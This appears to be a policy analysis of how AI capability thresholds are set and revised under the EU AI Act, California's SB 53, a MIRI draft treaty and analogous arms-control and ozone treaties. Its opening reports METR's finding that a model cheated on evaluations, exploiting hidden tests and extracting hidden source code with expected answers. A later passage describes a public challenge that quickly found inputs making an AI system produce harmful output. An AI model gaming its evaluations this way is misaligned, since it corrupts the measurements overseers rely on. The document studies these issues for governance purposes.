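METR's time horizon shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task, some of the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

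| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. At a doubling every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates is about 18 months of progress. An agreement with a 50-hour limit would have exempted GPT-5.6 under METR's standard rule but covered it under either alternative.

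Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. Counting them as failures gives the lowest figure, even though the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so an agreement would have to specify the wording as well as the scoring rule.

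METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It therefore believed that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR had to rely on judgement because the measurement was not reliable enough to show whether the model had crossed the threshold.

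That makes the evaluator's independence important. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

A more reliable score would still need interpreting. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an untrained person make a weapon. Righetti gives the hypothetical example of a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make one with a model's help, which would be more convincing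 evidence but take much longer than a set of automated questions.

### Who may change the thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models using both training compute and a judgement about capability. Under Article 51, a model is classified as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also classify a model this way, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

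According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the Commission's July 2025 guidelines let a provider contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk. Officials can therefore correct the result for a single model in either direction without changing the threshold.

The Commission changes the number itself by delegated act, as it does for the EU's dual-use list. Under Article 51(3) (text on ai-act-law.eu), it "shall" do so when necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art", for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators. No single member state can veto these changes.

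The paragraph requires the Commission to act but lets it decide when a change is necessary, and it sets no review date. It also does not specify whether the Commission should lower the threshold as algorithms improve or raise it as the leading models grow.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives officials a yearly deadline but no power to change the threshold it sets. The governor signed the act on 29 September 2025, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) lists 1 January 2026 as its effective date. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places additional duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million (Goodwin, 2025). More companies may cross the revenue threshold simply because the industry grows.

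By 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), California's Department of Technology must advise on whether the act's definitions of the models and companies it covers need changing, and in what way. The recommendations go to the state legislature, which can ignore them. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency revise the threshold itself, but the governor vetoed it.

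The US federal government has dropped two other arrangements. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let the Commerce Secretary revise that threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models above the same threshold. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a closed model is one whose developer does not publish them.

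The Diffusion Rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best model with published weights. Its effective limit would therefore have risen as open models improved, without a new decision. This resembles Wassenaar's criterion of foreign availability, since buyers could download the open models instead. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so nobody learned how well the adjustment worked.

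Companies revise their capability thresholds alone. Anthropic, for example, issued a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and no regulator or competitor had to approve it. Revision is therefore much faster than under any treaty, and a company can respond to a new danger as soon as it recognises one. A company can also move a threshold just as one of its models approaches it.

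### How the treaty proposals would set and revise a limit

Proposals for an international agreement differ on where regulation should begin. A review by Scholefield and colleagues lists thresholds of 10^21 operations in a treaty drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10^23 in one by Tolga Bilge, 10^24 in a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest. Parties that disagreed this much at the start could easily reopen the argument at each revision, even if they called the revision technical.

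Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think regulators may need to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows more time than that for objections alone.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers could train models above a compute threshold only with close oversight. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would audit these models during development. If the institutes judged a risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it, and they could add other metrics.

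This would give the decision to the people who run the tests, who would notice first if a threshold had stopped working. But the proposal does not cover how the institutes would agree on a number, how long they could take or what would happen if two of them disagreed. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty must include the United States and China to be effective. China had no official national institute when they wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that between them did similar work. The Chinese government would have to decide which of them could commit the country to a new limit.

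Institutes might also have different evidence. Some tests need access to a model's inner workings and staff with security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The other institutes would then have to rely on its results when discussing whether to move the threshold.

### The revision clauses in MIRI's draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives the power of revision mainly to the United States and China, which would at first make up its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would do the daily work. In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presented this November 2025 text as an example of a possible agreement.

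Article II sets three compute limits, all of which the drafters call guesses. Developers could not train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. They could not use more than 10^23 to train an existing model further, a limit meant for the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025. Training that used more than 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site.

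| Clause | Who acts | What they can change | Check on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article III, ordinary changes | Technical body, through the Director-General | Technical definitions, including the compute limits | Veto by either Council member |
| Article III, urgent changes | Director-General | Compute limits, the size of unmonitored chip clusters, the boundaries of banned research | Lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves |
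| Article IV | Technical body | Exemptions for activities it considers safe, even above 10^24 operations | Veto by either Council member |
| Article XIV | Executive Council | The articles themselves | Both members must agree |

Other parties could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. The Council could admit new members, and each would bring another veto. The drafters want to keep the Council small so that the agreement can respond quickly.

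The urgent procedure is the fastest in any of these proposals, because the Director-General could lower a limit on the day a danger appeared. But either government could restore the old limit by withholding approval for 30 days. Article III does not specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again. It also sets no deadline for vetoing an ordinary change, so it is unclear when one would become final.

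Some of the limits would have to change together. A private owner could keep chips equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. If the Council cut the monitoring limit to 10^21 operations, an unmonitored cluster of that size could pass it in under a day, so the permitted cluster size would have to shrink too. The urgent procedure covers both limits.

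In this design, capability tests support the compute limits. Under Article XIII, the technical body could test models trained within the limits to see how capable a given number of operations can now make a model, and use the results to propose new limits. The draft also bans research into more efficient training, partly to keep the compute limits meaningful. The tests would show whether efficiency was still improving despite the ban.

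Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It would also let one government block a permanent tightening. Their other safeguard is a review conference every three years, which they concede may be too infrequent. If the research ban failed and efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a limit could be off by a factor of 27 by the next conference.

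The draft is also unclear about which changes are technical. Article III lists the articles whose details the technical body may adjust, and it omits Article VIII, which restricts research. But the next paragraph lets the Director-General change the boundaries of restricted research in an emergency. Although the drafters assume in their commentary that lasting changes to those boundaries would go through Article III, a government that opposed such a change could insist that it needed a full amendment. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the distinction between amendments and technical changes in Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that article avoids such disputes over the Schedules only because it doesn't apply the distinction to them.

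## Which procedure would suit AI capability thresholds

Governments that had agreed on AI capability thresholds could revise them by consensus among national experts, as the Wassenaar states revise their lists. They could instead adopt a proposed change unless a government objects, and vote if one does, as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention do. They could also leave revisions to a standing body or a formula. The arguments for these models differ mainly over what the strongest AI powers would do when they disagree.

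### Consensus among national experts

The argument for the Wassenaar model goes like this:

1. A capability threshold depends on details, such as the harness and the scoring rule, that only specialists can judge.
2. National experts who negotiate for several months can usually find wording that fits both the technology and their governments' interests.
3. A government that has accepted a limit is more likely to enforce it than one that has lost a vote.
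4. A limit on AI works only if every state able to train advanced models enforces it.
5. The limit should therefore change only when all of those states agree.

The Wassenaar experts agreed on between half and four-fifths of proposals in the two years with published figures, so specialists can often settle the wording. But states that agree to limits do not always keep to them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews how comparable treaties ended. The United States accepted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, and withdrew in 2002. Russia agreed to New START, which limited nuclear weapons, and later suspended its participation.

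The main objection to consensus is that one state can block any change to the limit. Defenders can reply that no vote would make the United States or China obey a limit it had rejected. Scher and colleagues give both countries a veto in their draft treaty partly for this reason. But a veto also blocks the change for states that would have accepted it.

The EU could control quantum computers without Russia's agreement because its rule restrained European exporters, and Russia was only a possible buyer. With an AI limit, however, the objecting country would be one whose developers the limit has to restrain. Other governments could lower the limit for their own companies, but the objector's companies could keep training more capable models, and the cautious countries would fall behind. They could block sales of chips or chipmaking machines to the objector, which would put pressure on it but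 do little about the chips it already owned.

Negotiators also cannot count on adding a voting rule later. UN climate talks work by consensus because countries never agreed on how to vote. Depledge writes in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (2024) that the original draft rules included a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed it before the first conference in 1995. Adopting the rules of procedure itself requires consensus, so they are still a draft.

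Without a voting rule, countries have also disputed what consensus means. In 2009, objections from six countries prevented the formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord. A year later in Cancún, the conference president overruled Bolivia and declared that a single delegation had no right of veto. The talks still produced the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, but Depledge writes that a handful of objections led countries to abandon, weaken or postpone many other decisions.

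### Silence, with a vote if somebody objects

The Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified procedure rests on a different argument:

1. Most revisions matter little to most governments, so waiting for each of them to approve wastes time.
2. A government with a serious objection should be able to make all the parties consider it.
3. It should not be able to keep an outdated limit in force alone, because other countries also bear the danger.
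4. A government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to bargain.
5. Silence should therefore count as acceptance, and an objection should lead to a vote.

The 2019 amendment supports the point about bargaining, since Russia delayed the Western proposal by about eight months but could not stop it. It is much weaker evidence that a major power would obey a limit imposed by a vote, because the parties adopted the Novichok entries by consensus and have never added a chemical to the Schedules over a standing objection. Russia also gave up little by accepting the entries, since the general-purpose criterion already banned the agents as weapons, whereas a lower AI limit could end a company's most valuable project.

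An outvoted AI power might withdraw. States can also withdraw under consensus, and after a vote the new limit would at least apply to the remaining states, but they might not keep it for long. Scher and colleagues warn that if one country left to develop superintelligence, others might follow.

States might also leave the power in the agreement and ignore the result. Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2008) describes a trade-off between getting states to comply and getting all the relevant states to take part. Requiring each state's consent helps with compliance but lets states whose participation matters stay out. Helfer argues that binding states without their consent helps with both problems only where obeying is each state's best choice whatever the others do. Elsewhere, states are still tempted to break the rule.

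Whether AI limits meet that condition depends on what governments believe. They would have reason to obey a limit even after losing a vote if they thought that a model above it would endanger their own population whoever trained it, but they would still want to build the model if they thought it would mainly give them a military advantage. Finke assumes that states willing to negotiate a limit on AI would regard the risk as comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s, which makes voting look much more workable than it would today.

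### How the Montreal Protocol binds a minority

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets a large majority of parties change the limits on these chemicals for everyone. Article 2(9) calls such a change an adjustment. The parties base adjustments on expert assessments, and the secretariat must circulate each proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

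The parties must first make "every effort" to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, which must include more than half of the voting developing countries covered by Article 5 and more than half of the other voting parties. If 60 Article 5 countries and 40 others vote, an adjustment needs 67 votes, including at least 31 from Article 5 countries and 21 from the others. Twenty industrialised countries could therefore defeat a proposal that the other 80 states supported.

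The adjustment binds every party and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them. Any party may adopt stricter measures at home.

An earlier version of the rule gave more weight to countries that used more of the chemicals, by requiring the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The parties replaced that condition with the separate majorities in 1990, according to the amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

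Parties used the procedure at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The adjusted schedule for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosols, cut each country's permitted consumption to a quarter of its 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, with exceptions for essential uses and developing countries. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal* (2007) records a later revision of the schedule for hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a related group of chemicals.

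The possibility of a vote may encourage compromise, as it may have done with the Novichok entries. Depledge describes this effect in the climate talks, where parties can vote on some procedural questions and the threat of a vote has usually made objectors back down.

Adjustments take about as long as changes to the Schedules. The London dates come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the Copenhagen date of effect from the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, and the Vienna dates from the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

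| Meeting | Adopted | Took effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 251 |
| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 301 |
| Vienna | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 242 |

The six months' notice before each meeting comes on top of these figures, so the Vienna adjustments needed at least 14 months.

An AI agreement could copy the double majority by putting the countries that train the most advanced models in one group and the rest in another. Suppose 100 countries vote, five of them in the advanced group. A new limit would need 67 votes, including three of the five and 48 of the other 95. Countries without an AI industry could not impose a limit on the advanced group on their own, and no single member of that group could block one.

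The result depends on the size of the advanced group. If only the United States and China belonged to it, a majority would require both countries whenever both voted, so each would regain its veto. The older Montreal condition has a similar weakness. If drafters substituted computing power for consumption, a country that owned more than half of the parties' AI chips could block every change alone.

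The Protocol also had advantages that an AI agreement might lack. It restricts trade with countries that stay out and helps developing countries pay to comply, so obeying an adjustment is often in a government's interest. Ozone depletion is also slow and roughly linear, as Finke points out, while AI progress is fast and exponential.

Finally, adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the Protocol's lists. Adding one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it. If an AI agreement worked the same way, its parties could quickly change the permitted score on an existing test, but they would need ratification to add a test for a newly discovered danger. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting parties add chemicals to the Schedules through the simplified procedure.

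### A standing body or a formula

Supporters of delegation start from the delays:

1. Some AI limits have to change within months to stay useful.
2. Governments cannot negotiate or vote on every change that quickly.
3. They can agree in advance on what a limit is for, and let the people who run the tests choose the number.
4. A standing body or a formula should therefore make the changes.

Fast revision matters less for limits tied to a fixed danger, because these may need changing only when testers learn they misjudged where the danger begins.

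The strongest objection is to the idea that governments can agree on the aim and leave the rest to experts. Finke considers a council of experts that would decide when AI restrictions could end, and expects governments to disagree with it. They might weigh risks differently, for example by caring more about unemployment than about AI systems escaping human control, or they might be more or less cautious than the council. A government that foresaw either disagreement would see the council as a limit on its sovereignty and be less likely to join.

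Drafters could address this by narrowing the body's task. For instance, they could let it lower a limit by at most a factor of three in a year and require a vote for any larger cut. Finke also suggests asking experts to judge specific technical questions instead of whether AI is safe.

Even a specific question can get a misleading answer. Finke describes a developer that paid testers to look for inputs that would make its AI system produce harmful output. After a combined 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. The developer then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found methods that worked on all ten. A body that had to relax a limit after the first result would have relaxed it too soon.

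A formula requires less trust from governments, because they approve it once and can calculate most of its effects beforehand. The Montreal Protocol's schedule for CFCs worked this way, with each cut taking effect on a set date. But companies could influence a formula that used their models' test scores, which they could not do with fixed dates. Finke expects companies with an economic stake to work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing a limit, whatever the condition's purpose.

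A schedule based only on dates avoids that problem but cannot respond to new evidence. Governments that relied on a schedule or a formula would still need a procedure to correct it, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol used adjustments for this purpose.

### What AI governance researchers conclude

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five sets of security agreements for lessons about AI. They covered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, the START treaties on nuclear arms, the OPCW, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. They concluded that relying heavily on consensus can cause gridlock, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and that bilateral agreements can avoid this but may collapse after a political crisis.

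The claim about bilateral agreements needs qualifying. Agreement is easier to reach with two members, but the commission that oversaw New START also decided by consensus, so either country could block a decision. Wasil and colleagues themselves report that Russia had not met the United States there since October 2021.

They also list Russia's blocking of Wassenaar updates under non-compliance, and report accusations that it violated the Arrangement. But under a consensus rule, every member has the right to withhold consent. This matters for AI because a treaty body could punish a violation but could do nothing about a lawful veto.

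For AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest giving the leading countries permanent seats or extra decision-making power while still representing every region. The IAEA's 35-member board reserves 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. When a decision needs two-thirds of the board, those 13 could block it together, because the other 22 would be two votes short, but none could block it alone. Similar seats in an AI agreement would protect the leading powers without giving any one of them a veto.

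They also want AI institutions to employ technical staff skilled enough to interpret model evaluations and follow new developments. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, had a support unit of three full-time employees.

Other researchers doubt that any existing institution would be a good template for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports considerable criticism of the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI". Several of the proposals it reviews combine functions from different bodies, including the UN's climate science panel and its civil aviation agency.

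*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a practical reason for seeking consensus. It considers AI chips with built-in mechanisms that enforce agreed rules. Under this approach, there would be a limit on how many chips without these mechanisms anyone may connect, and states would have to keep renegotiating it up or down as they learned more. They would need some form of consensus, because nothing could stop a country that makes its own chips from leaving the mechanisms out.

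### A limit that turns out too loose

Suppose an agreement forbids the release of any model that scores above 50% on a test of how well it guides an untrained person through making a nerve agent. On 1 January, new trials show that models scoring 35% already give such a person enough help to make one. A government immediately proposes lowering the limit to 30%.

The dates below assume 365-day years and are based on the timing of real cases. The Wassenaar row uses the American delay after the 2014 Plenary (169 days) and the EU's delay after the 2024 Plenary (345 days). The Convention row uses the Convention's deadlines if nobody objects and the 2019 timetable if somebody does. The Montreal row follows the timing of the Vienna adjustments. The formula sets the limit five points below the lowest score at which trials have found a danger.

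| Procedure | All states willing | One major AI power opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar model | Plenary agrees on 4 December; national rules apply from 22 May to 14 November of the next year | Limit stays at 50% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention model | Approved on 30 June, in force on 27 December | Vote on 27 November, in force on 8 June of the next year |
| Montreal model | Adopted on 7 December, in force on 5 August of the next year | Same dates, if the proposal wins both majorities |
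| Emergency power in the MIRI draft | In force on 1 January, permanent if approved by 31 January | In force on 1 January, lapses after 30 days |
| Formula | In force on 1 January | In force on 1 January |

Under the Montreal model, opposition adds no delay, because every proposal goes to a meeting anyway. If every government agrees, the Convention's silence period is faster, because governments don't have to wait for a meeting. They could also shorten the wait after approval to 19 days, as they did for the Rabta factory in Libya, and bring the new limit into force on 19 July. National laws might still take longer to change under either treaty.

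Under the Convention model, states can adopt a limit that one power opposes, but that power might never have to obey it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, so a power that lost the vote on 27 November and gave notice that day would leave on 25 February, more than three months before the new limit took effect.

Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, which would let the power leave on 27 March, still before the limit applied. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice, so the power would be bound until the following 27 November. Even if it had given notice when it objected on 30 June, the new limit would bind it for about three weeks. The draft also obliges a departing state to remove or disable its large AI chip clusters.

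Finke's shorter notice period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up. That could happen quickly, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A longer period would better protect the agreement from members who dislike a decision. Drafters could get that protection with a short period by making new limits take effect before a state could withdraw.

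The emergency power takes effect at once but lasts only a month if one country opposes it. The formula applies despite opposition, but it worked only because the trials produced the number it required. If the trials had revealed a danger that the test did not measure, the formula would have left the limit at 50%, and governments would have had to use another procedure.

### A limit that turns out too strict

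Now suppose the trials show that models scoring below 75% give an untrained person no useful help. The 50% limit is blocking harmless models, some of which may be useful to chemists and doctors, so a government proposes raising it to 70%.

| Procedure | All states willing | One major AI power opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar model | Same dates as for a tighter limit | Limit stays at 50% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention model | Approved on 30 June, in force on 19 July with the Rabta wait | Vote on 27 November, in force on 29 December with the same wait |
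| Montreal model | In force on 5 August of the next year | Same date, if the proposal wins both majorities |
| MIRI draft | No emergency route; ordinary change with no deadline | Veto keeps the limit at 50% |
| Formula | In force on 1 January | In force on 1 January |

The shorter wait in the Convention row is reasonable because companies need less time to prepare for a relaxed rule.

AI limits could be harder to relax than the Convention's rules on saxitoxin and factory conversion were, because AI limits also affect competition between countries. A country whose models scored well below 50% would lose nothing by keeping the existing limit, but raising it would let the country's rivals move further ahead. Under the Wassenaar model or the MIRI draft, that country could hold back the leaders by refusing its consent. Finke expects some actors to work to keep restrictions in place even after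 AI development has become safe.

A state might instead object in good faith because it thinks the trials were wrong. Under a rule like Montreal's, it could keep the stricter limit at home, but this would not protect it from a nerve agent made with a foreign model. Relaxing a limit by formula is also risky because the tests may be wrong. The developer's experience with the public challenge suggests that a test could underestimate what users can get from a model, and the formula would then raise the limit immediately.

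These risks favour making a limit easier to tighten than to relax. If a safe model is delayed for a year, its users lose a year of benefits, but releasing a dangerous one could cause irreversible harm. This rule could also discourage tightening, however, because governments that expected to be stuck with a stricter limit would have more reason to oppose it. Giving a tighter limit an expiry date would reduce that fear, since to renew it, its supporters would have to show that it was still necessary.

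In Finke's proposal, the whole agreement would expire after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The parties would have to accept these conditions, so the organisation could not impose any that they considered too lax or too strict. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This helps a government that wants the limits gone, because it may only have to refuse an extension.

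### The choices for drafters

The four existing or proposed treaties answer the same questions differently.

| Choice | Wassenaar Arrangement | Chemical Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a change | Any member | Any party | Parties, using expert assessments | Technical body |
| What silence means | Consent at the Plenary | Acceptance after 90 days | No formal role | An emergency limit lapses after 30 days |
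| What one objection does | Blocks the change | Sends it to the Conference | Leads to a vote | Blocks it, if from a Council member |
| What applies during deadlock | Old limit | Old list | Old schedule | Old limit |
| Can a new limit bind at once? | No | No | Only if the decision sets an early date | Yes, for 30 days |

**Who may propose.** The longest delay in the Novichok case was the 21 years before any government made a proposal. Letting an evaluation body propose AI limits, and requiring it to do so when a test reaches an agreed result, would reduce the political risk of proposing them. Governments should keep the right to propose limits too, in case the body is slow or its tests miss something. A proposal from a government that disagrees with the evaluators would also give other governments a chance to question the evaluators' methods.

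Counting silence as acceptance suits an agreement with many members, because most will have no advanced AI developers and little to say about a particular threshold. A 90-day objection period is long given how fast AI changes, but a very short one would give governments that lack AI specialists too little time to get advice.

Under the Convention, an objection keeps the old list in force until the Conference decides. Drafters of an AI agreement could instead let the new limit apply while the objection is pending. An objecting state would then want a quick vote, whereas under the Convention's rule it gains from delay. A double majority like the Montreal Protocol's would settle the objection without letting many small states override all the AI powers.

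When members deadlock, all four treaties leave the old rule in place, which is safe if the limit is too strict but dangerous if it is too loose. A general ban on developing or releasing dangerous models, comparable to the Convention's general-purpose criterion, would offer some protection in the meantime, but only if somebody could recognise such a model and was willing to act. Drafters could also decide in advance that the stricter of two disputed limits applies for a fixed period.

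Only the MIRI draft lets an official set an emergency limit that binds at once. It also lets the technical body pause an individual training run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, which restrains one developer without changing the limit for everybody. Either power needs a time limit, or a temporary measure could become permanent without the states' approval. Thirty days may be too short, though, for governments to examine disputed evidence and hold a vote.

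Drafters could combine these features. In the example of the limit that was too loose, the evaluation body could lower it from 50% to 30% on 1 January for up to 180 days. Governments would have until 1 April to object. If none did, the new limit would become permanent. If one did, the parties would vote before 30 June, and the limit would return to 50% unless a double majority approved the change.

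An AI power that opposed the measure would be bound from the first day, and because withdrawal would require 12 months' notice, it could not leave before the vote. But the measure would end on a fixed date unless most of the other advanced countries supported it. That protection might persuade a government to accept a limit it had not approved, though probably not a government that expected to be alone on most votes.
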